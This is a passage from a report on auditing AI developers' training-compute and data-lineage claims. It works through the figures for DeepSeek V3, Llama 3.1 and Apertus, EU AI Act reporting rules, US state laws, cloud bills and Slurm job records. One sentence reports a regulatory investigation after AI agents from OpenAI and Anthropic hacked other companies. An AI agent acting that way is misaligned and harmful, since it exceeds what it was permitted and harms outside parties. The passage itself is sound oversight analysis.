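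Low FP8 utilisation is also to be expected for V3 because its experts sit on different chips, which must keep exchanging data. Epoch AI estimated that sending tokens to their experts during the forward pass would alone take more than 11 days if all the traffic used the slower network between servers. All the communication of this kind could easily have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by communicating and computing at the same time, but it still set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

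The published figures are therefore plausible, but their agreement may not independently confirm the token count. DeepSeek states that V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek probably calculated the total from the token count and a measured speed rather than adding up hours from a job record.

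The later paper by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. It reports 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, a figure that is itself calculated from a rate of 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens every 19.926 seconds. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take just over 54 days and 2.667 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the published total. That leaves almost no time for hardware failures, restarts or the early period when DeepSeek trained with smaller batches. DeepSeek describes the run as remarkably stable, with no rollbacks, but losing practically no time on 2,048 chips would be extraordinary.

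Other developers do this too. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes Meta's paper on an older model, LLaMA 65B, which gives a speed of 380 tokens per second per chip and derives a training time of about 21 days for 1.4 trillion tokens. This is a sensible way to tell readers how much compute a run takes, but if a developer invented the token count, the calculated total would change to match, so agreement between the two has a likelihood ratio of about 1. An auditor would need the hours from someone who metered them. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so for much of its computing there may be no outside provider to ask.

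A later stage of V3's training is a better test of the formulas. After pretraining, DeepSeek spent 119,000 GPU-hours teaching the model to handle longer texts, with 1,000 steps on sequences of 32K tokens and 1,000 on sequences of 128K. At the batch sizes used, this comes to about 126 billion tokens. Using the BF16 peak, the implied utilisation is under 7% with the simple formula and about 25% when attention is included. An auditor who left out attention would think most of the computing had gone on something else, and would look for undeclared training that had not happened.

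Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, checked V3 differently, using general formulas for how compute grows with a model's dimensions. The predicted totals were 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for all of V3's training. The match is partly luck, because Press assumed that most of the training used sequences of 32K tokens, while the technical report gives 4K for pretraining. The check still shows that DeepSeek's figures are ordinary for a model of this kind.

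Patel and colleagues, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, call the widely quoted training cost of $6 million wrong. They estimate that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware and that its servers represent a total investment of about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek got its figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours, which include the later training stages, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its technical report excludes earlier research and experiments from that sum, and Epoch AI's calculation leaves out experiments and staff as well. Patel and colleagues include the cost of owning a whole fleet and developing new methods on it, so their estimate for the company and Epoch AI's for the training run can both be right.

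For an auditor, the most important figure in their estimate is the size of the fleet. They believe DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, have access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. The V3 run used 2,048 of them, or about 4%, for less than two months. Even a perfect account of those GPU-hours would cover only a small part of the compute available to the company.

### Llama 3.1 405B

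Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B make a better test, because the GPU-hours don't follow automatically from the other numbers. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* lists 15.6 trillion training tokens and BF16 as the number format.

The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the compute budget in Meta's paper. Over 30.84 million GPU-hours, that is 341 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of the BF16 peak. With Erben and colleagues' detailed figure of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the implied utilisation is 37%.

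*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports somewhat higher utilisation, at 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 and 38% for the longest sequences. Those figures measure speed while training was running, whereas the GPU-hours presumably include interruptions. On 16,384 chips with ordinary sequences, each chip performed 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 28.2 million GPU-hours, or 91% of the 30.84 million on the model card. Meta's paper reports useful training time of over 90%, so lost time explains the gap fairly well.

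This check is more convincing than the V3 comparison because the hours, the speed and the useful time could have been inconsistent with each other. But all three figures come from Meta, which trained the model on its own clusters, so the check mainly tests whether Meta's account is consistent. How closely the figures match also depends on how attention is counted. If every attention comparison is included, the implied utilisation rises to about 40% and the lost time shrinks to a few percent. A few percent of 15.6 trillion tokens is still hundreds of billions.

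An auditor could run a benchmark to get a utilisation figure that doesn't come from the developer. NVIDIA's published test of Llama 3.1 405B trains the model for 50 steps on synthetic data and records the time per step, so it doesn't require access to anyone's corpus. On 576 to 2,304 chips, the BF16 version reached 54% to 55% utilisation, well above Meta's 38% to 43%.

The difference has plausible innocent causes. Meta used up to seven times as many chips, and larger clusters usually lose more time to communication. NVIDIA also had newer software and counts every attention comparison. Its worked calculation uses 16 groups of attention heads where Meta's paper lists 8, which inflates the result by about 1%. But if the same model on the same type of chip can run at anything from 38% to 55% without any misreporting, a benchmark is only a rough guide to what a particular developer achieved. A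 test on the developer's own cluster and software would be a much better guide.

### Apertus and the smaller Llama models

Apertus, the recent Swiss model described earlier, matches the hypothetical run in size and token count. It trained on Nvidia's GH200 chips, whose graphics processor has about the same peak BF16 throughput as the H100. The published total of around 6 million GPU-hours implies about 30% utilisation. That total excludes downtime, so utilisation calculated from a complete bill would be lower.

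The model card for Llama 3.1 also gives GPU-hours for the two smaller models in the family. If they saw 15.6 trillion tokens like the largest one, the simple formula gives the following:

| Model | GPU-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 26% |
| Apertus 70B | About 6 million | At most about 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 35% |

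The 8B model's utilization falls below the usual range, and including attention raises it only to about 16%. Perhaps small models ran less efficiently on Meta's clusters, or the hours cover more than one training run. An auditor who treated 20% as a firm minimum would have flagged the model in either case, so a value outside the usual range is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof of lying.

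Comparing the two 70B models also shows how much an assumed utilisation can mislead. At 40% utilisation, training on 15 trillion tokens should take 4.4 million GPU-hours, but Apertus needed at least 6 million. An auditor who assumed 40% would conclude that the chips had processed about 20 trillion tokens, and would wrongly suspect that 5 trillion were missing from the records.

An outsider can check Apertus more thoroughly because its team published the code for preparing its training data. With that code, the outsider can rebuild the corpus and count the tokens without relying on the team's total. An outsider with similar chips could also rerun a few hundred steps of the published training code to estimate the utilisation. The GPU-hours would still have to come from the job records of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The centre helped develop Apertus, so an auditor should not treat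 its records as coming from an unrelated provider.

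## What developers must report and who can check it

A developer can report its training compute honestly and still give a figure that doesn't match its chip logs, because reporting rules leave out some of the work the chips did. The EU's rules are an example. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what to count. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

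### What counts as training compute

Developers may estimate compute from their chips, from the model's architecture or by any other method. They must document their assumptions, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30% in their best judgement. Every operation counts equally whatever its number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not change the reported figure, even though it cuts GPU-hours.

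Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training text written by another model) that isn't publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. Developers need not count compute used for safety evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, training a teacher model, or calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

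Other researchers propose different rules for what to count. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out synthetic data generation, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which text in a dataset is synthetic or which model wrote it, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists it among the things to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything a project uses, including abandoned branches and repeated arithmetic. They argue that if any category is exempt, developers can assign work to it that they would rather not report. Their example is DeepSeek's published cost for V3, which didn't include training R1, the model used as V3's teacher. The Commission's rules would allow the same omission in a compute figure.

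To see how much the definitions matter, suppose the developer of the hypothetical run also did three other things. It repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, spent 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on failed experiments, and had a private 70-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens, of which it kept 1 trillion for the corpus. Writing text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the synthetic data cost 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives the totals in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

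| Work | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Writing synthetic text | 1.4 | Not counted | 1.4 |
| Repeated arithmetic | Not counted | Not counted | 2.1 |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted | 1.0 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.3 | 10.8 |

The chips performed 10.8 × 10²⁴ operations in total, 40% more than the developer would have to report under the Commission's rules. That gap is wider than the 30% error margin, although nobody has made a mistake. The choice of definition also determines whether the model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold.

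The developer could have two correct figures under the EU guidelines alone. It would compare 7.7 × 10²⁴ with the threshold. But for a model without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which here is 6.3 × 10²⁴.

The reported figure can also include compute that appears in none of the developer's logs. For example, if a developer starts from weights that another company trained, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's total.

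An auditor therefore can't check the declared figure just by comparing it with the total from the chip logs. A better starting point is the itemised, auditable report that Casper and colleagues propose, in which developers justify each estimate and exemption. An auditor could then use the table's four rows to move from one definition to another and see what remained unexplained.

For a lineage claim, the report should also list the compute spent on filtering as a separate item, because a record of the filter running is some evidence that the developer filtered its data. Erben and colleagues would exclude data preprocessing from the compute total, and Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material. Both exclusions make sense for a regulatory threshold, but they could remove evidence of filtering. A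 filter with 1 billion parameters that read 15 trillion tokens would use about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of the main training run, which would be hard to notice in a total.

The error margin is also large compared with the quantities an auditor cares about. In the example, 30% of the Commission's figure is 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the same model on another 5.5 trillion tokens.

### Requiring two estimates

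One of the European Commission's worked examples shows why a single estimate can be unreliable. The annex describes an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours to train. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the simple formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The highest token count among the annex's other examples is 36 trillion. If this model had trained on that many, utilisation would have been only about 17%. Either the chips ran much less efficiently than the Commission assumed or the hours covered other work.

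Under the tenfold test that Erben and colleagues propose, developers would have to report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate. If the estimates failed the test, or conflicted with other information about the training, the regulator could ask for the inputs and a more detailed justification, or make a third estimate from the energy used. The Commission's guidelines let developers choose one method, so they don't generally require both estimates.

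The threshold is high because honest estimates can differ a lot. For DeepSeek's training on longer texts, an analyst who used the simple formula and assumed 40% utilisation would have found roughly a sixfold gap. A tenfold gap would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a problem, but a smaller gap would do little to rule one out.

The comparison can't catch fraud, because the developer supplies both sets of inputs. To verify them directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. Erben and colleagues also suggest accepting averages for the number of chips, their utilisation and the running time instead of a log from every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so individual logs would be unwieldy. Averages are reasonable for a routine report, but an auditor would need the detailed logs to match them to particular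 jobs.

### How precise the figures must be

EU developers record most of these quantities in the *Model Documentation Form* or an equivalent document. The form is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sees the form only on request. National authorities get less detailed versions of some of the figures through the AI Office. The public gets a separate summary of the training data, in the format set by the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

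| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | One of three bands |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not required |
| Chip use | Chip-days, to at least one significant figure | Not required | Not required |
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | Not required |
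| Energy | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Not required |

Rounding matters most for chip use. The hypothetical run took 4.4 million GPU-hours, or about 183,000 H100-days, which a developer could report as 2 × 10⁵. That rounded figure covers anything from 3.6 to 6.0 million GPU-hours. An auditor using that range would calculate a utilisation between about 30% and 49%. Even if the auditor knew that utilisation was exactly 40%, the token count could be anywhere from 12 to 20 trillion. By contrast, a reported token count rounded to 1.5 × 10¹³ would be accurate to within half a trillion tokens. A provider's exact GPU-hours would therefore add a lot to what an auditor could learn from the form.

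The form also asks for the size of the training data, which isn't the same as the number of tokens seen in training. The Commission's annex gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens. An auditor who put the size of that corpus into the compute formula would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. The number of passes may appear in the form's free-text description of the training process, so the auditor should look there.

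Anyone relying on the public summary has far less information. Its three size bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit. The hypothetical developer would select the top band whether its corpus contained 15 trillion tokens or 150 trillion. Developers may give an approximate size in another unit instead, and they may leave constantly changing datasets out of the estimate.

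The summary covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, which helps with exclusivity. But it gives little evidence about filtering. A developer that filters a large public archive still lists the archive under the same name, though it should describe in general terms how it chose the parts it used. The section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Virology papers are legal, so a developer could remove or keep them without mentioning it there.

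The European Commission also says that, when supervising these summaries, the AI Office will not check whether a developer used specific content. The part of a lineage claim that identifies the data used therefore remains largely untested, and publication does not mean a summary has been verified. It would be unfair to blame the template for this, because the summaries exist mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

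Developers were slow to publish even these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. By early August there were 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026). The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, has since raised its count to 80 and lists 46 models whose summaries it could not find (*GPAI Training Transparency*). It gives Apertus an A for transparency, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and DeepSeek-V4 a D+.

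These grades measure the quality of disclosure, so an A doesn't mean anyone has confirmed the contents. Some of the gaps would directly hinder an audit. AI Accountability Lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and an outsider can't rebuild the corpus without knowing that. Google published one document for a whole family of models even though it trained them differently, which makes it hard to tell which data went into which model.

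### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

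The power to request information is the most useful one for checking a lineage claim. An evaluation can show that a model has extensive knowledge of virology, but not how much text it was trained on or which job produced it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) requires signatories to provide, on request, the documentation form and any additional information the AI Office needs for its tasks. That wording seems broad enough to cover invoices or job records, provided the AI Office can show why it needs them.

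A request is only useful if the records still exist. Signatories to the code commit to keeping old versions of their model documentation for 10 years after a model's release, but not necessarily the raw logs behind it. They also agree to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", which should prevent accidental changes but offers less protection against a developer that deliberately changes its records. The form does ask for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a digest of the released file, where available.

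The AI Office is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), and lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. The case concerns the agents' actions rather than their training data, but a narrow reading of the Act could also make it harder to demand records of internal training runs.

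Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone won't be enough, because developers still partly define the standards by which the AI Office judges them. Filtering has the same problem. If a developer decides what counts as hazardous, an auditor can confirm that the filter ran and still know little about what it removed. Martino Lena would have developers disclose such choices using a public taxonomy, but would not dictate them. Hungary has proposed going further on access by placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

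### State laws in the US

California's Training Data Transparency Act is the state law that deals most directly with training data, but it requires only a high-level summary. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

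California's SB 53, a separate law on the most advanced models, applies to developers above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers need a compute estimate to know whether they are covered, but the law's main duties are to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also centres on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those duties would not normally give an auditor access to job records or data logs.

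Whistleblower protection might do more than the reporting duties to help verify a lineage claim. An engineer who launched a training job may know which files it read, and could reveal an undeclared corpus that would not show up in any total. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits help with lineage claims will depend on their scope. An auditor who checks a developer against its own safety framework would have much more reason to examine filtering records if the framework promised filtering.

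### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have voluntarily given outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations that will each work within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

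Employees of a large company don't all see the same systems, so giving an assessor the same access as an employee may not be enough to check a lineage claim. The assessor would need to search the job records and data-loader logs directly, rather than ask the training team for extracts. The records would still come from the developer's own machines, but an assessor who can search the whole scheduler might find a training job that the developer left off its list, which would be impossible from the documentation form alone.

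## Cloud bills and job records

A cloud provider's bill covers every chip a developer rented from that provider, including chips on machines that the developer's scheduler doesn't manage, which a search of the scheduler would miss. The bill is also independent evidence, unless the developer owns the cloud provider or has close ties to it. However, a bill records an amount of rented time, which is hard to link to a particular model.

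### Estimating a customer's compute

Heim and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much compute a customer used on a particular cluster. A customer that rents chips for a certain time has a compute budget, which it can use for one large training run, many small ones, or running finished models for users. There are two ways to estimate that budget.

The theoretical budget is the amount of arithmetic the rented chips could have done. The provider estimates it by applying the earlier hardware-based formula to the whole rental period, assuming a utilisation rate.

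Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run rented its 8,192 H100s for 90 days, or 17.7 million GPU-hours. The chips could have performed 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed, ten times what the run needed, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation, four times what it needed. The provider can do this calculation from its billing data, without looking at anything the customer ran.

The empirical budget comes from measurements of the hardware. Chips contain performance counters, which record quantities such as the number of instructions executed. A provider can also measure how much data moves in and out of each chip's memory and between chips. If these measurements showed that the chips had averaged 30% of their peak over the 90 days, the budget would fall to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This figure is more accurate, but it requires more access. A customer who rents bare servers manages all the software on them, so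 the provider may be able to measure only network traffic and power.

Both budgets are upper bounds on any single run. The theoretical budget can include time when the chips were idle, and even a perfect count of operations wouldn't show which job each one belonged to. The theoretical budget is an upper bound only if the assumed utilisation is at least as high as the real one. If an auditor assumed 40% and the developer reached 55%, the limit would be about 27% too low. Each budget also covers only one cluster, so it would miss any part of a run that continued on another.

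### What a bill leaves out

Heim and colleagues found that providers bill on-demand servers in units ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved servers in units from days to months. On-demand charges are therefore better for dating a run. For example, a hypothetical 22.5-day run on servers reserved for 90 days might appear as three monthly charges.

The bill may also show only the amount charged. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At those prices, a $10 million bill could cover 3.3 to 6.7 million GPU-hours, so an auditor should always ask for the number of hours.

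Reserved chips can sit idle, and some bills now show part of that idle time. Microsoft's *What is FOCUS?* describes FOCUS as an open specification that gives cost data from cloud, software and on-premises services a common format. FOCUS's *Capacity Reservation Status* requires providers that support capacity reservations to include a column marking each reservation charge as used or unused. FOCUS's *Analyze capacity reservations on compute costs* gives a database query that separates used reservations, unused reservations and computing bought without a reservation.

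Unused hours are about the best explanation an auditor could get for a gap, because the evidence comes from the provider and nobody can have trained a model during those hours. But "used" probably means only that a server was running. The server may have had no job on it, and an auditor would have to check the scheduler's records to find that out. Or it may have had a job whose chips spent most of their time waiting for data, which would show up only in performance counters or the training log.

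Matching usage to the invoice the customer paid should also become easier. Version 1.4 of FOCUS, ratified on 4 June 2026, added invoice details and billing periods, though cloudmagazin (2026) reported at the time that providers had yet to add the new fields to their exports. According to Heim and colleagues, no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. An auditor would therefore have to ask the provider, for example, how it charges for a server that fails halfway through an hour.

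Providers also meter the data going in and out of a cluster, and sometimes bill for it. Heavy traffic between the cluster and outside machines during a training run could mean that those machines took part in the training. The auditor should then find out who rented them.

### From invoice to checkpoint

A cloud bill for chips doesn't name the model that the customer trained on them. To connect the two, the auditor has to match four pairs of records:

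| Records to match | Identifiers they may share |
|---|---|
| Invoice and rented servers | Billing account, reservation ID, dates |
| Rented servers and scheduler jobs | Server ID, node name, times |
| Scheduler jobs and a named run | Job ID, working directory, submitted command |
| Named run and checkpoints | File location, time saved, step number |

The FOCUS query groups charges by billing account and reservation, so the auditor can add up the charges for the dates of the run and ask the provider which servers they cover. This fails if several projects share a reservation, as they did for the successor to Apertus. In that case, the provider can confirm the total, but only the developer can say how its projects divided it.

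**Servers to jobs.** A cloud provider identifies a server by an instance ID, while Slurm uses a node name, so the auditor needs a record that contains both. Slurm's source code includes a listing with the node name, instance ID, and start and end times. AWS's *pcluster describe-cluster-instances* documents a command that lists the servers in a cluster with their instance IDs and launch times. The auditor needs the times because a replacement server may take the node name of one that failed.

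If nobody saved this mapping, the auditor can still compare totals. At eight chips per node, the hypothetical run used 1,024 nodes. A job that held all of them for a day should appear on the bill as 196,608 GPU-hours.

Slurm's `sacct` command retrieves records of past jobs, which can help match jobs to a training run. The fields listed in SchedMD's *sacct* documentation include nodes, times, allocated resources, the working directory and the full command that submitted the job. The submission command can be especially useful if it names a configuration file, because that file may specify the model and dataset.

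A job ID alone doesn't reliably identify a job. Slurm keeps the same ID when it puts a failed job back in the queue, and it restarts the numbering after reaching a maximum. Slurm therefore also gives every attempt its own identifier, the SLUID. By default, sacct shows only the latest record for each job ID. Suppose a job on all 1,024 nodes ran for 20 hours, failed, and then ran for another four. The default output would show a four-hour job, and 163,840 GPU-hours would seem to be missing from the scheduler's records.

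Other defaults can make an extract incomplete even when no one is hiding anything. By default, an ordinary user's query returns only that user's jobs since midnight on the cluster where they ran the command. The auditor should watch an administrator run the query for all users, clusters and job attempts over the whole rental period.

A job's labels are weaker evidence than its times. The user chooses the job's name, and people can edit its "comment" and "extra" fields afterwards. Slurm keeps the script that launched a job only if the cluster's administrator has enabled this. Without the script, the job's name and directory may be the main evidence that it belonged to a particular run. Slurm stores the contents of its database in lower case, so a case-sensitive search for a job's name may miss it.

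**Run to checkpoints.** The standard job record doesn't list the files a job wrote, so the auditor has to match checkpoints to the run by location and time. The auditor can then test the match against the training speed. The hypothetical run processed 15 trillion tokens in 22.5 days, or about 667 billion a day. If each step used 16 million tokens, two checkpoints saved a day apart should differ by about 41,700 steps. A difference of 80,000 would mean the job ran much faster than claimed, the batches were smaller, or some of the training happened elsewhere. Deleted checkpoints and rollbacks make this comparison harder, as they would for K2-Horizon.

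In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a registry that would supply this last link directly. Data-centre operators would record what their chips did, along with the checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds needed to repeat each training run. A verifier could then repeat short stretches of a run and compare the results. The registry would contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so they suggest keeping it encrypted except inside a data centre that both sides trust.

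An auditor who completes all four steps will have an account of how the rented hours were used, but the provider usually supplies only the number of hours. A match is therefore better evidence of the run's size and dates than of which model it produced.

### The unexplained hours

The hypothetical run accounts for 4.4 million of the 17.7 million GPU-hours, or a quarter. The residual 13.3 million GPU-hours would be enough, at the same utilisation, to train the same model on another 45 trillion tokens. A large residual is expected, because most of a developer's research computing normally goes on things other than the final training run.

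Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models, according to Denain and Wu. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They also found that final runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

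The OpenAI figure is rough because it rests on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. OpenAI also spread some of its research costs over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess how many. But even if we count only the $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training, final runs make up about 16% of it. The cost of the runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, or 86 to 396 million GPU-hours. An auditor could get the actual spending and GPU-hours from the bill and the job records.

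Denain and Wu warn that their percentages measure spending, not computing operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations than of the cost. Spending is still more useful for checking a bill, because the provider charges for time whether or not the chips are busy.

An auditor should be careful about applying these percentages to a single cluster, because they compare a company's final runs with all its research computing over about a year. The bill in the example covers one cluster for 90 days. If the developer ran its experiments on other machines, this cluster should have much less unexplained time.

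A large residual is expected whether the lineage claim is true or false, so its size alone is weak evidence. For a whole company, the residual can be enormous. At $2 per GPU-hour, the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on other research in 2024 would buy about 2.25 billion GPU-hours, enough for about 500 copies of the hypothetical run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's research spending was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

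The auditor therefore needs to know what the developer did with the rest of the time. Suppose the developer declares the synthetic text and failed experiments from the earlier example, and that 10% of the time billed for the main run was lost to failures and restarts. The utilisation figures for the side projects are invented, but 10% utilisation for generating text is within the ranges Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning (training on practice tasks), where models also spend much of their time generating text.

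| Use | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Utilisation | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 6.3 | 40% | 4.4 |
| Failures and restarts | None useful | – | 0.5 |
| Writing synthetic text | 1.4 | 10% | 3.9 |
| Failed experiments | 1.0 | 20% | 1.4 |
| Unexplained | Unknown | Unknown | 7.5 |
| Total rented | | | 17.7 |

The synthetic text and the experiments together need less than half as much arithmetic as the main run but take more GPU-hours. An auditor who assumed 40% utilisation for everything would attribute only 1.7 million GPU-hours to them and wrongly treat another 3.6 million as unexplained.

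The table also relies heavily on the developer's explanations. If the true utilisation for writing text was 20%, that work took only 2 million hours, and the developer must account for the other 1.9 million some other way. The auditor should ask for the job records behind each row and check some of the jobs' outputs. For example, ten trillion tokens of synthetic text should have left files or at least a record of their deletion.

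### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues include this kind of reconciliation in a wider framework designed for international agreements on AI. A verifier has to check that the declared uses of computing happened as described and that the models, data and code have the required properties. The verifier also has to show that the known clusters had no large undeclared uses and that no large hidden clusters exist.

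For a lineage claim, the declared use is a training run on the filtered corpus, and the required property is that the corpus lacks the hazardous material. Bills and job records can confirm the date and rough size of the run but not the contents of the corpus. These records are most useful for finding undeclared work on known clusters. To find hidden clusters, an auditor needs to know about suppliers that the developer hasn't named.

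Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating developer needs to get past only one check. Perfect records from one cluster therefore do little to establish exclusivity if nobody has looked for other clusters.

They also give "compute accounting" a stricter meaning than Heim and colleagues do. Estimating the total isn't enough. The verifier must compare it with the declared uses and show that they explain a high proportion of it. One of their methods converts the declared arithmetic into chip time:

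GPU-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per GPU-hour × utilisation)

They recommend a deliberately high estimate of utilisation, so that a developer can't hide GPU time by running more efficiently than the auditor assumed. At 55%, about what NVIDIA reached in its test of Llama 3.1 405B, the formula accounts for only 3.2 million of the hypothetical run's GPU-hours. If the run actually achieved 40%, an honest developer would have to explain the other 1.2 million hours. But if the auditor assumed 40% and the developer reached 55%, the developer could have used those 1.2 million hours to process another 5.6 trillion tokens.

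Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding false alarms by using the best utilisation achievable in practice rather than a large overestimate. The verifier could help the developer reach that level. Such help might make sense in a treaty between states, but would be an unusual job for a company's auditor. A short test on the developer's own cluster would be simpler, if the developer allows it.

Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, so the auditor doesn't have to explain every hour. In the example, 7.5 million hours remain, and a second run of the same size would need 4.4 million at 40% utilisation. The auditor can rule out a second full run by explaining about 3 million more. If the run could reach 55% utilisation, it would need fewer hours, and the auditor would have to explain more than 4 million.

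This could be good evidence that the developer did not secretly pretrain the same model on an unfiltered corpus using that cluster. It would be much weaker evidence against brief further training. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens takes about 29,500 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, less than 0.2% of the rental. No realistic reconciliation of 17.7 million hours will be exact enough to detect that, so the auditor would have to find the job in the scheduler or learn about it from someone who worked on it.

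Scher and Thiergart identify recomputation as another difficulty. A developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the declared total doesn't establish that the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ came from recomputation. The auditor should ask for the recomputation settings and check them against the training code.

### Several suppliers

Large developers may rent computing capacity from several companies at once. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic, so a full account of Anthropic's computing could require records from at least three companies, some of which compete with it.

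A common billing format such as FOCUS makes it easier to combine the charges, but GPU-hours on different chips aren't equivalent. The auditor has to convert each supplier's hours into FLOP using the peak speed of its chips and a suitable utilisation rate. The auditor also has to add up the unexplained time across all the clusters, because several small amounts could together leave room for one large run.

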